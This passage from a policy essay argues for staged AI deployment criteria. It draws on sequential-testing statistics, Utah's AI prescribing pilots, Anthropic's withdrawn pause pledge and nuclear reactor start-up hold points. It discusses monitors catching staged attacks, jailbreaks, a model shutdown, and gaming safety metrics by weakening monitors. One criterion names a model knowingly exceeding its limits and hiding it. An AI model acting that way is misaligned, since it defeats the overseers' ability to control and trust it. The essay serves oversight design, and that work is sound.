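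where *C* is the value that keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. For five checks, *C* is about 2.04.

| Check | Share of the data | *z* needed | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

An early result has to be overwhelming, but the last threshold is only slightly stricter than that of an ordinary test, so the researcher loses little by looking early. Monitoring boards in clinical trials often use such thresholds.

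A developer that watches a limited release faces the same problem. Suppose one serious incident a week would be too many, and the developer will expand the release after three weeks without one. If the true rate is one a week, the chance of three incident-free weeks is e<sup>−3</sup>, or about 5%. But if the developer responds to each failed trial by starting another, the chance that at least one of five trials succeeds is about 23%. The developer could keep that chance near 5% by allowing at most five trials and requiring about 4.6 incident-free weeks in each.

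Restarting a stage is fair when the developer has fixed the cause of an incident, because the old data come from a system that no longer exists. However, a company that updates its filters every week can nearly always point to some change to justify a restart. A limit on restarts, set before the stage begins, would stop the company from restarting until it passes by chance.

The developer also has to decide in advance what it will measure. If it tracks 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Fixing the criteria in advance shouldn't delay a response to bad news. A false alarm causes some delay, while a false all-clear can expose millions of people to harm, so expanding should require much stronger evidence than stopping.

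### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has used fixed counts to decide when AI systems may prescribe medicine with less supervision. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and other topical treatments. Two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, doctors review a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

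To move on, Nolla must reach the 100th patient, agree with the doctors 95% of the time and have no serious adverse events. The stages last at least four and eight weeks, and the state must approve each move in writing. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance".

Two other companies, Doctronic and Legion Health, have pilots for renewing prescriptions. The numbers for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and those for Legion come from a summary by the same office.

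| Pilot | Doctors review before issue | Doctors review every case afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: renewals of nearly 200 common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion: renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla: new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients, 95% agreement | Up to 500 patients, 95% agreement | 10% each month |

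The reason the numbers differ is not obvious. Nolla's system has the harder job because it makes a diagnosis, yet its first stage has the fewest patients and its pass mark is lower than Legion's. The low risk of acne creams may justify that, as may the use of two doctors. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. This is a reason to accept a short first stage, but neither it nor the state's list of questions and answers explains the choice of 100 or 500.

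Samples of 100 or 500 patients are large enough to detect a system that fails badly, but too small to show much more. If the doctors agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. A system whose true rate was 90% would still pass about 6% of the time. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on the rate of such events. With 500 patients, the bound is 0.6%. The real rate for acne creams is surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes from decades of ordinary use.

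Doctronic's early results show how much depends on how a measure is defined. The case review section of its agreement names "physician concordance" as a benchmark but gives no pass mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Under a 95% rule like Nolla's, Doctronic would fail on one definition and pass on the other. Doctors also thought that 31% of the system's clinical referrals to them were overly cautious, so a measure that included those would be lower still.

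Utah changed Doctronic's criteria during the pilot. At first the whole system could advance after 250 prescriptions. Now each group of medicines has to reach 250 separately, and the state must still approve the move. The new rule is stricter and makes more sense, since good results with blood pressure pills are weak evidence of how the system will do with antidepressants. The change also suggests that the first version was partly a guess, and that a sensible regulator needs a way to correct such guesses.

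In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Officials invited the board to examine the agreement rates with them and noted that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The pilot's stages thus gave the board and the department something specific to argue about.

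Bressman (2026) objects in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that companies define their own benchmarks and then persuade regulators that these are adequate. The state replies in its published answers that companies may only propose benchmarks, which the AI office and the relevant agency must approve with advice from clinicians. Both can be right, because whoever proposes the benchmarks has a good deal of influence over the final ones.

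A frontier developer could copy the form of these agreements more easily than their measures. A doctor can judge whether a prescription is right by looking at it, but someone reviewing a coding session often can't tell whether the user owns the software or plans to attack it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Advance criteria are useful only if the developer keeps to them when they become burdensome. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of model capability would need. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

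Version 3.0 replaced that promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would no longer keep its commitment to pause or delay new models, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company had also found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and adds a roadmap of public goals for safety against which the company will grade its progress. Anthropic presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

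Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Mowshowitz describes a common expectation that Anthropic will make some effort on safety but do little that would interfere with its business. He also asks why any other company should make such a safety commitment if Anthropic can't.

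Anthropic gave two kinds of reason for dropping its promise, ambiguous thresholds and competition. If the thresholds were ambiguous, the company needed clearer ones or a rule for inconclusive tests. Competition would have been a reason to drop the promise however clear the thresholds were. A company that can rewrite its own criteria is most likely to do so when following them would put it at a disadvantage, which is also when the public most needs them.

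The episode is weaker evidence against fixing criteria in advance for a single expansion. A company that pauses development could lose its place among the leaders, but it loses much less by keeping a model with its current users for another month. A developer could also promise not to loosen the criteria for a stage once that stage has begun. Any relaxation would then apply only to a later model, and the developer would have to make the change before it knew whether that model would meet the existing criteria.

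Anthropic's written promise was still useful after the company withdrew it, because everyone could see what had changed. A company that had always relied on its judgement could have lowered its standards without anyone noticing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that other revisions to safety frameworks had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless companies publish a log of changes and the reasons for them.

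### What fixed criteria get wrong

Thresholds based on the computing power used in training show how a fixed criterion can go out of date. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a previous US federal one was 10<sup>26</sup>. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) grants that computing power is easy to measure and known before training. But developers can arrange their training to stay below the threshold, better algorithms achieve more with less computing power, and further training can add abilities at little extra cost. De Mooy would use a number only to decide which models need a closer look, and then test what those models can do.

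Companies can also game a measure of safety. Suppose a developer may expand only if its monitors flag fewer than one session in 10,000. It could meet that criterion by making the monitors less sensitive. In Utah, an AI company could raise its agreement rate by sending every difficult case to a doctor. That wouldn't harm patients, but the rate would then show little about how well the system handles those cases. Another weakness is that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews behind its first results, though the state has begun an independent review.

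A criterion may measure the wrong thing even if nobody games it. For example, agreement between a doctor and an AI system does not show that the patient got better, and a busy doctor who sees the system's recommendation first may go along with it. A fixed list of criteria can also leave out a serious danger, as Anthropic's capability thresholds left out cyber attacks.

These objections are strong reasons not to expand deployment automatically once a model meets its targets, but much weaker reasons to expand it when the model has missed them. If a threshold is out of date because models have become more dangerous, decision-makers should be able to use their judgement to stop an expansion even though the model has met its targets. Sometimes a threshold will be too strict, and a developer will hold back a model that is safe enough. The developer should then have a way to proceed, but it can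 reasonably be expected to explain its reasons first.

### Criteria that allow for exceptions

To advance in Utah's pilots, a company must both meet a numerical benchmark and get the state's approval. Officials can use their discretion to delay an expansion but not to rush one. Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months. The drawback is that a cautious official could withhold approval indefinitely, even from a company that had met every target.

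A more flexible design would treat the criteria as presumptions. If the model meets them, the developer may expand deployment unless a named reviewer objects with written reasons. If the model misses them, the developer may not expand it unless it publishes its reasons for doing so and someone with no stake in the launch agrees. De Mooy proposes something similar for government reviews. Each review would end in one of a short list of outcomes, from "proceed" to restriction under a named legal power, with a written rationale.

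The developer should publish its reasons before it expands deployment, while others can still object. It should also publish how often it departs from its criteria. One exception may reflect an unusual case, but if a developer makes an exception at every launch, either the criteria are wrong or it isn't following them.

Security is a poor reason to keep everything about the criteria secret. De Mooy points out that US export rules have included public thresholds for decades, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. An AI developer could publish the share of staged attacks that its monitors must catch without revealing how the attacks work. The US government could do the same with its unpublished criteria.

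### Triggers for stepping back

When a developer decides what would justify an expansion, it should also decide what would make it reverse that expansion. After the expansion, customers will have built products on the model and the company will have revenue to lose, so an ambiguous incident will look more tolerable than it would have before.

Utah's rules for pilots like Nolla's include such a trigger. The company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI system then stops prescribing on its own, and doctors go back to reviewing every case before a prescription is issued. Nobody has to prove first that the system caused the harm. This makes the later stages easier to justify, because a mistake should not last long once someone notices it.

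The table sketches paired criteria for a developer that moves a hosted model from vetted organisations to the public. The numbers are illustrations only.

| Measure | Expand only if | Step back if |
|---|---|---|
| Staged attacks that monitors catch | At least 190 of 200 | Fewer than 180 of 200 in any monthly test |
| Jailbreaks that unlock serious harm | Skilled testers find none in an agreed number of hours | Anyone confirms one and the developer can't block it within a day |
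| Sessions that monitoring covers | At least 99% | Below 95% for a full day |
| Model knowingly exceeds its limits and hides it | No confirmed case since the last fix | One confirmed case with serious consequences |

The gap between the two columns is deliberate because, with a single threshold of 190, a monitor that really catches 95% of attacks would fail many of its monthly tests by chance, and the deployment would keep moving back and forth. With a lower limit of 180, such a monitor would trigger a step-back in only about one test in a thousand.

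A trigger also gives the developer a reason not to find incidents. Utah has outside auditors examine records of the systems' decisions, with patients' identities removed, and a frontier developer would need a similar check. The developer would also have to keep the earlier stage ready for use, with the old filters working and the list of vetted customers up to date. Otherwise, in an emergency, it could only leave the model available to everyone or switch it off for everyone, including the hospitals and security teams that depend on it.

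## How are nuclear reactors brought to full power?

Nuclear engineers have used hold points and step-back triggers for decades. When a company starts a new reactor in the United States, it loads the fuel, begins a very weak chain reaction and then raises the power in steps, testing the plant at each step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civil reactors, decides whether the company may load the fuel but leaves most decisions about later steps to the company.

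Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia went through the whole sequence between August 2022 and July 2023. Southern Nuclear runs the reactor, and Georgia Power owns the largest share.

### Permission to load fuel

The NRC licensed Vogtle 3 in February 2012, before most of the plant existed. NRC's *Combined License Vogtle Electric Generating Plant Unit 3* listed the inspections, tests and analyses Southern had to carry out and the result each had to produce. There were 398 of these by the end, according to a Georgia Power statement quoted by Egan (2022) in *Vogtle Unit 3 Receives Important NRC Finding*. Southern could ask to change the design during construction, and could start building the changed part before a final decision if the NRC gave preliminary agreement. If the NRC then refused the change, Southern had to restore the original design.

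Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 52.103(g) (eCFR), nobody may operate such a reactor until the NRC finds that it meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. This is a default-hold, meaning the reactor stays off if the NRC does nothing. NRC staff recommend the finding, and the director of the agency's reactor office makes it.

Southern finished showing that it had met the criteria on 29 July 2022, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022), and the NRC made its finding on 3 August. The NRC could decide on 398 results in five days because its staff had been reviewing Southern's notices and inspecting the work throughout construction, as the notice in the Federal Register (2022) explains, so little remained to check. A reviewer of AI models could save time in the same way by following the evidence during a limited release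 instead of waiting for a file at the end.

### The climb to full power

After the finding, Southern needed no further permission from the NRC. The licence divided the start-up into phases. In each phase, Southern had to run a set of tests and confirm that the results were within the predicted range, or show in some other way that the systems worked as intended. Once it had notified the NRC in writing that it had done this, it could begin the next phase.

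| Step at Vogtle 3 | What had to come first | Who released it | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading the fuel | Proof that the plant met every acceptance criterion | NRC, by a formal finding | From 13 October 2022 |
| First chain reaction, and power up to 5% | Tests with the fuel in place but no chain reaction | Southern, by written notice | 6 March 2023 |
| Power up to 100%, for testing only | Low-power tests | Southern, by written notice | On the grid from 1 April 2023 |
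| Normal operation | Tests at rising levels of power | Southern, by written notice | 31 July 2023 |

The notices could be very short. The last one, *Combined License (COL) License Condition 2.D.(5)(d) Completion of Power Ascension Tests* (Coleman, 2023), notified the NRC on 28 July that Southern had completed the tests successfully, but included no test results. The unit was in commercial operation three days later.

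The start-up took longer than Southern had planned. In January 2023, with the fuel loaded but no chain reaction yet, operators found that a pipe in the cooling system vibrated during testing, and workers had to brace it. This and smaller faults delayed the first chain reaction. In June, a worn hydrogen seal in the main generator delayed the start-up by about another month. The reactor had already met all 398 criteria when the pipe began to vibrate, so even a long list of checks, written years ahead and verified by a regulator, did not reveal every problem.

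The pipe also shows why the order of the tests matters. NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), the agency's main guide to start-up testing, notes that faults are easier to correct before a running reactor has built up much radioactive material. It also recommends ordering the tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. A developer would follow the same principle if it tested its monitoring on staged attacks before admitting users whose misuse only the monitoring could catch.

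Operators also test the shutdown equipment. Davis (2023), in *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 3*, reports that between April and June, Southern ran tests at 25%, 50% and 75% of full power. Southern cut the outside electricity supply at 25% and 50%, and deliberately tripped the plant from 100%. In another test, operators shut the reactor down from a workstation outside the main control room and had to keep it stable for at least 30 minutes. NRC inspectors watched both shutdown tests and found no problems.

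### The operator's own hold points

Between 5% and 100% power, the operator controls the hold points. The NRC's guide recommends at least three for a reactor of Vogtle's type, at about 25%, 50% and 75%. At each one, people designated by the operator review the results and decide whether to continue. Plants organise these reviews differently. According to the South Texas plant's safety report, *STPEGS UFSAR*, for example, a Joint Test Group recommends approval of the results from tests before fuel loading, and its chairman, who manages the start-up, approves them.

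The people who review the test results work for a company that loses money every day the plant stands idle, so they have the same conflict of interest as an AI executive who approves a launch. Nuclear regulators tolerate this conflict for several reasons. The criteria are mostly numbers the operator wrote down before the test, so a reviewer has less room to call a bad result acceptable. Operators make the test procedures available to the NRC about 60 days before using them. NRC inspectors work at the site, and at Vogtle, Southern had 24 hours under its licence to report any breach of the conditions on fuel loading and power levels. Lying to the NRC is a crime, and the agency can order a shutdown.

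AI developers have copied reactor operators' internal review without most of the outside oversight that goes with it. METR's staff at Anthropic come closest to resident inspectors, but they cannot order Anthropic to do anything. If an AI regulator had on-site inspectors, published criteria and the power to shut a model down, it could reasonably let developers approve many deployment expansions themselves.

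### The Vermont Yankee power increase

A company can also raise the maximum power of a reactor that has run for decades. In 2003 Entergy asked to raise the maximum power of its Vermont Yankee plant by 20%, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts of heat. The NRC approved the increase in March 2006, after more than two years and 11,000 staff-hours of review (NRC, 2006). That is about two months of full-time work for 30 people, which a large AI developer or a well-funded agency could devote to reviewing its most important deployment expansions.

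One remaining worry was the steam dryer, a large metal structure above the core that removes water droplets from the steam. After a similar power increase at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, faster steam had caused vibrations that badly damaged the dryers, and loose pieces of metal could have jammed a valve. Vermont Yankee's dryer had no instruments, so Entergy had to measure pressure changes in the steam pipes and use them to calculate the stress on the dryer.

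The NRC therefore attached a condition to the new limit (Ennis, 2006, *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*). During the climb, Entergy had to read 32 strain gauges on the steam pipes every hour. At 105%, 110% and 115% of the old maximum, it had to hold the power steady for 24 hours, inspect the plant and send the NRC an evaluation of the dryer. It could not go higher until 96 hours after the NRC's project manager had confirmed receipt. The three stops therefore took at least 15 days in total, about as long as the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

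Entergy also had two limits for the gauge readings. The upper limit corresponded to a stress of 13,600 pounds per square inch, the level at which metal fatigue becomes a danger under the industry's engineering code. If a reading passed it, Entergy had to reduce power. The lower limit was 80% of that stress, and if a reading reached it, Entergy had to stop raising power until engineers determined whether it was safe to continue.

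The readings reached the lower limit twice, according to *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee* (Manoly, 2006) and a second memo by Manoly, an NRC engineering manager.

| Date in 2006 | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | 100% | Entergy begins the climb |
| 5 March | 105% | One steam pipe reaches the lower limit, and Entergy stops |
| 26 March | 105% | Entergy submits its analysis |
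| 31 March | 105% | NRC staff do not object to 110% |
| 6 April | 112.5% | The same pipe reaches the lower limit again |
| 20 April | 112.5% | Entergy submits a new analysis |
| 21 April | 112.5% | NRC staff do not object to 115% |
| 25 April | 115% | NRC approves the rise to 120% |

After the first stop, Entergy raised the limit on the gauge readings but kept the stress limit at 13,600. The change was probably justified, though a company that raises a limit after reaching it deserves suspicion. Entergy had learned from better instruments and a better model that a given reading meant less stress than it had assumed, and the NRC checked the work with help from Argonne National Laboratory. Even if every steam pipe had reached the new upper limit, the calculated stress at the dryer's weakest point would have been 9,866. After the second stop, Entergy increased its allowance for error in the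 model from 15% to 25%, which made part of the new limit stricter.

An AI developer that has promised not to loosen its criteria during a stage could use the same division. It would keep the amount of harm it accepts fixed, but could correct its estimate of how much harm a given measurement implies, if someone outside the company checked the correction. For example, if it learned that half its flags came from a harmless software tool, it could reasonably allow more flags, but no more attacks than before.

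### Did silence allow the increase?

Taken by itself, the licence condition let Entergy raise the power without the NRC's approval once 96 hours had passed. That period began only when the project manager confirmed receipt of the evaluation, so an evaluation that nobody at the NRC had noticed could not have started it.

The NRC (2006) told Massachusetts state legislators that Entergy had also formally committed not to go above a hold point if NRC staff found a safety concern in the data. An objection would therefore have stopped the power increase, but a lack of response would not. The staff told Entergy on 31 March and 21 April that they did not object, and the agency wrote in its letter that it had "approved" the last step, although the licence did not require approval.

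Officials and OpenAI left a similar ambiguity in July 2026, when the White House denied that GPT-5.6 had needed the government's permission, while others said the government had given it. The ambiguity mattered much less at Vermont Yankee because everyone could read which data Entergy had to provide, how long it had to wait and what effect an objection would have.

The condition also gave Entergy 90 days from the amendment to resolve the uncertainties in its dryer analysis. If it had missed that deadline, it would have had to return to the old power level. Under such a rule, a company can't keep its expansion if it fails to finish the analysis it promised.

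People near the plant had some say, but not enough to delay the increase. In 2004, Vermont's public service department and a citizens' group, the New England Coalition, asked for a hearing, and a licensing board granted it. The NRC put the increase into effect before the hearing ended because it judged that the change involved no significant hazard. The reactor's neighbours still had a formal place to object, which the people whom a misused AI model could harm do not have.

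### Consent in the United Kingdom

Britain's regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), can require its own approval at more of the steps. Every British nuclear site licence carries the same 36 conditions. Condition 21 covers commissioning, which means testing a new plant and bringing it into use. The operator must divide this work into stages where appropriate, and needs the ONR's consent to start any stage the ONR specifies. Another condition lets the ONR require consent before a reactor restarts after a periodic maintenance shutdown.

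Where the ONR has specified a stage, the operator must wait for its consent before proceeding. Elsewhere the operator follows its own procedures, which may include hold points. The ONR can therefore concentrate on the steps that worry it most, and can choose different steps for a new design than for a familiar one. The American licence for Vogtle fixed in 2012 which steps needed the NRC's consent. This gave Southern more certainty but left the NRC less room to add a consent later without changing the licence or issuing an order.

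The British arrangement seems the better model for AI, because nobody can know years ahead which expansion will be dangerous. It gives the regulator wide discretion, though. An AI law could limit this by requiring the regulator to name the stages that need its consent, and to do so before the first of them begins, so that officials could not add a hold point just before a launch.

### How far the analogy goes

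Writers on AI often cite nuclear regulation. In 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international body for superintelligence, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.) listed power generation among the industries in which governments license risky activities. Both proposals concern who should inspect or license AI, not how a reactor is brought to full power, which is closer to a staged deployment. Whether that comparison helps depends on three features of a reactor.

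Before a reactor's first chain reaction, engineers predict how much boron, which absorbs neutrons, the cooling water should contain when the reaction just sustains itself. They then measure the actual amount. If the two numbers differ, the engineers have misunderstood something about the reactor, even if the measured value looks safe.

Model deployment has a weak equivalent, in that OpenAI can compare its forecasts of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rules with what happens in real use. But those forecasts aren't based on a theory of how the model works, so a mismatch reveals much less about the cause than it would for a reactor. Engineers can also apply test results from one reactor to the next. Southern asked to skip some tests at Vogtle because an earlier reactor of the same design had passed them. This is harder with frontier models because each new one behaves somewhat differently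 from the last.

Developers could still adopt the habit of treating a surprisingly good result as a warning. If a company expects its filter to block 400 requests per million sessions and it blocks 20, users may be attempting fewer attacks than it expected, or the filter may be missing most attacks. The company should find out which before it expands the deployment.

A reactor at 5% power produces a twentieth of the heat it would at full power and builds up radioactive material more slowly, so an accident is easier to control. Everyday errors by AI models, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong file, similarly increase with the number of sessions.

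Deliberate misuse does not follow this pattern, because one capable attacker can do more harm than a million ordinary users. Going from 20 organisations to 21 could add most of the danger if the last one is malicious. Reactors have sudden effects too, and engineers at Vermont Yankee raised power in small steps because steam resonating in the pipes could make vibrations jump at a particular power level. Misuse is different because attackers look for gaps in the monitoring.

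Control rods can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% of full power (roughly 200 megawatts at Vogtle), so the plant must keep cooling it. A developer can also shut off a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some danger remains afterwards, because nothing can remove what attackers have already learned. Developers have no comparable way to shut off a model once its weights are published.

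| Feature of a reactor | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements that engineers can compare with a physical prediction | Partly: forecasts, but no theory behind them | Hardly: the developer sees little of what people do |
| Hazard that grows with power in a known way | For everyday errors, but not for deliberate misuse | For everyday errors, but not for deliberate misuse |
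| Power that operators can cut quickly | Yes, though some harm remains | No |

Hold points caused little of the roughly seven-year delay in Vogtle 3's entry into service, which weakens the objection that nuclear methods would make AI as slow and expensive as nuclear power. The NRC's finding took five days once Southern had finished its part. Vermont Yankee had clearance for the last step of its power increase after less than eight weeks, much of which Entergy spent on its own analysis. The more serious difficulty is preparing the criteria and predictions. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks would have to prepare them much faster than a reactor operator does, and they would be less reliable.

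### A hold point for an AI model

The parts of the reactor process that also apply to AI could fit into a short set of conditions. To take illustrative numbers, suppose a developer offers a hosted model to 200 vetted organisations and wants to admit 1,000, then 5,000, and finally the public.

- Before each step, the developer publishes a range for each important measurement. For example, it might expect the filter to block between 200 and 600 requests per million sessions, and the model to overstep its instructions in 0.5% to 1% of coding tasks.
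- The developer holds the deployment at each level for two weeks. A result outside its range, in either direction, stops the expansion until the developer has explained it.
- A separate, higher limit triggers an immediate return to the previous level. The developer may not loosen this limit during the release.
- At each level, the developer rehearses the return by moving some accounts back to the earlier stage and checking that the old safeguards work.
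- The developer sends the results to a named outside reviewer. For the steps to 1,000 and 5,000 organisations, it may go ahead four working days after the reviewer confirms receipt, unless the reviewer objects in writing.
- For the step to the public, it needs the reviewer's written consent.
- If the developer has expanded with an open question about its measurements and has not answered it within 90 days, the deployment returns to 200 organisations.

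The last step in a model's deployment has a stricter rule because it is the first to admit unvetted users, whereas a reactor at 75% power is the same machine that will run at 100%.

The forecasts would be partly guesswork at first, but they would become more useful as the reviewer saw how often the developer's earlier forecasts had been right. A developer whose forecasts are repeatedly wrong would have good reason to expand in smaller steps, even if nothing has gone badly yet.

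## How does the default shift the burden of proof?

Under the conditions above, a developer could admit 5,000 organisations to a hosted model unless a reviewer objected, but would need the reviewer's written consent to admit the public. If the reviewer studied the evidence and could not decide, the 5,000 organisations would get access and the public would not.

The burden of proof covers three separate things: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if it is inconclusive. The default settles only the third. For example, a law could make a developer hand over everything it knows about a model and still let the expansion go ahead unless a regulator showed that the expansion was dangerous.

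Confusing who must prove safety with how much they must prove can turn a reasonable demand into an impossible one. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) compares two rules that both place the burden on whoever wants to go ahead. The Wingspread Statement, signed by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists in 1998, does not specify how much they must prove. A stricter version, from the environmentalist Brent Blackwelder, would stop an activity until science shows that "the damage will not occur". Read literally, that requires certainty, a standard no frontier model could meet. Kaivanto puts the standard for a criminal conviction lower, at just over 99%.

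### A simple decision rule

Let *p* be the chance that an expansion leads to serious harm, *L* the cost of that harm, and *B* the benefit of expanding now. The expansion is worthwhile on average if

*pL* < *B*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/*L*.

Suppose the benefit *B* is $10 million and the loss *L* is a $2 billion bank theft, a ratio of 1 to 200. The limit on *p* is then 1/200, or 0.5%, so the developer should expand only if the chance of avoiding serious harm is above 99.5%. This threshold is stricter than Kaivanto's figure for a criminal conviction, and it follows from the size of the possible loss, without any special principle of caution.

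Now suppose that tests and monitoring show only that *p* is between 0.1% and 2%. The expected harm is then between 0.2 and 4, compared with a benefit of 1. Under a default-hold, the deployment stays at its current stage because nobody has shown that *p* is below 0.5%. Under a default-expansion, it moves to the next stage because nobody has shown that *p* is above 0.5%.

A decision-maker could try to avoid relying on a default by averaging over the range. If every value is equally likely, the average is 1.05%, and the developer should hold. If the odds are four to one that *p* is 0.1% rather than 2%, the average is 0.48%, and the developer should expand, though only just. Reasonable people could defend either assumption, and the developer will probably prefer the second.

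Kaivanto's model suggests why such disputes can be hard to resolve. If people think scientists cannot tell a safe system from a dangerous one, their choice depends entirely on how bad they expect each kind of mistake to be. Groups with different expectations will then reach opposite conclusions, and more test results will not change their minds.

### The value of waiting

A developer can usually wait, learn more and decide later, an option the rule above leaves out. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the value of that option using a choice between preserving a redwood forest and opening it to clear-cut logging. The authorities can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but they cannot undo the logging. Arrow and Fisher concluded that anyone weighing an irreversible step should count the lost options against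 it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let *V* be the net benefit, in the later period, of having gone ahead, and let the net benefit of not going ahead be zero. Somebody who waits and learns *V* will go ahead only if it is positive. Somebody who has to decide without learning *V* can use only its average. The value of being able to learn first is

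E[max(0, *V*)] − max(0, E[*V*]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This can never be negative, because new information can be ignored if it is no help. Fisher admits to having made the common mistake of using the average and leaving this value out.

In the example, suppose the benefit and the risk are spread evenly over ten months, the lower value of *p* is four times as likely as the higher one, and another month of testing will reveal which value is right.

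| Choice | What happens | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | Nobody can reverse it | 0.04 |
| Wait a month, then decide | The developer expands only if *p* is 0.1% | 0.576 |
| Expand a hosted model now | The developer steps back after a month if *p* is 2% | 0.580 |

Waiting is far better than publishing the weights immediately, even though publishing passes the simple test. Waiting would still be better if the tests took nine months. For the hosted model, waiting is very slightly worse than expanding, because the developer can use what it learns either way. This assumes that reversing the expansion ends the risk, which is too optimistic because attackers keep what they have learned. But waiting is valuable in this example mostly because the developer cannot recall published weights.

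### When waiting does not pay

Fisher points out that the option to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. If the extra month of testing revealed nothing, waiting would reduce the expected benefit from 0.04 to 0.036. A default-hold therefore needs someone to gather evidence that could change the decision. Another month with the same vetted partners may provide very little of it. If only wider use can supply the missing evidence, a small, reversible expansion is better than a long wait.

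Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two opposing kinds of irreversibility. Lasting environmental damage is a reason to act early, while money sunk into prevention is a reason to wait until the need is clearer. Expanding a model's deployment involves a similar conflict. A developer that publishes weights too soon cannot recall them, and one that holds back a tool that would have found a flaw in a hospital's software cannot undo the attack that follows. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) concludes that waiting to learn more makes sense only if very little is lost by delaying.

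The forest example is also simpler than many real choices because it is all or nothing. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a society that can choose how much of a possibly harmful product to use. They found that the prospect of better science justifies cutting back early only under quite restrictive conditions on people's attitudes to risk. A developer that can choose between 1,000 users and a million faces a choice more like that society's. So the promise of better evidence next month is not always a reason to keep the current stage small.

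### Who looks for the evidence

The default also affects how much evidence developers produce. Under a default-hold, a developer that wants to expand deployment has to find out whether the model is safe enough and convince somebody else that it is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that such a rule could encourage developers to release models in phases, which would make oversight more reliable.

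When deployment expands by default, the reviewer has to find the problem. The developer has less reason to look for one, because anything it finds can only delay the launch. The reviewer often lacks the means to look. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) considers the $15 million budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, too small to assess models systematically. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, puts CAISI's staff at about 30. Researchers at Amazon, not CAISI, reported the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 shutdown.

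*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the legal case for putting the burden on developers. It cites Judge Christopher Weeramantry, who dissented in 1995 when the International Court of Justice refused to let New Zealand continue a case over French nuclear tests. Weeramantry thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when damage might be irreversible, because the party causing the danger may hold most of the information about it. This is a strong argument for making developers produce the evidence, but a weaker one for a default-hold, because the evidence could still be inconclusive even if a developer handed over everything.

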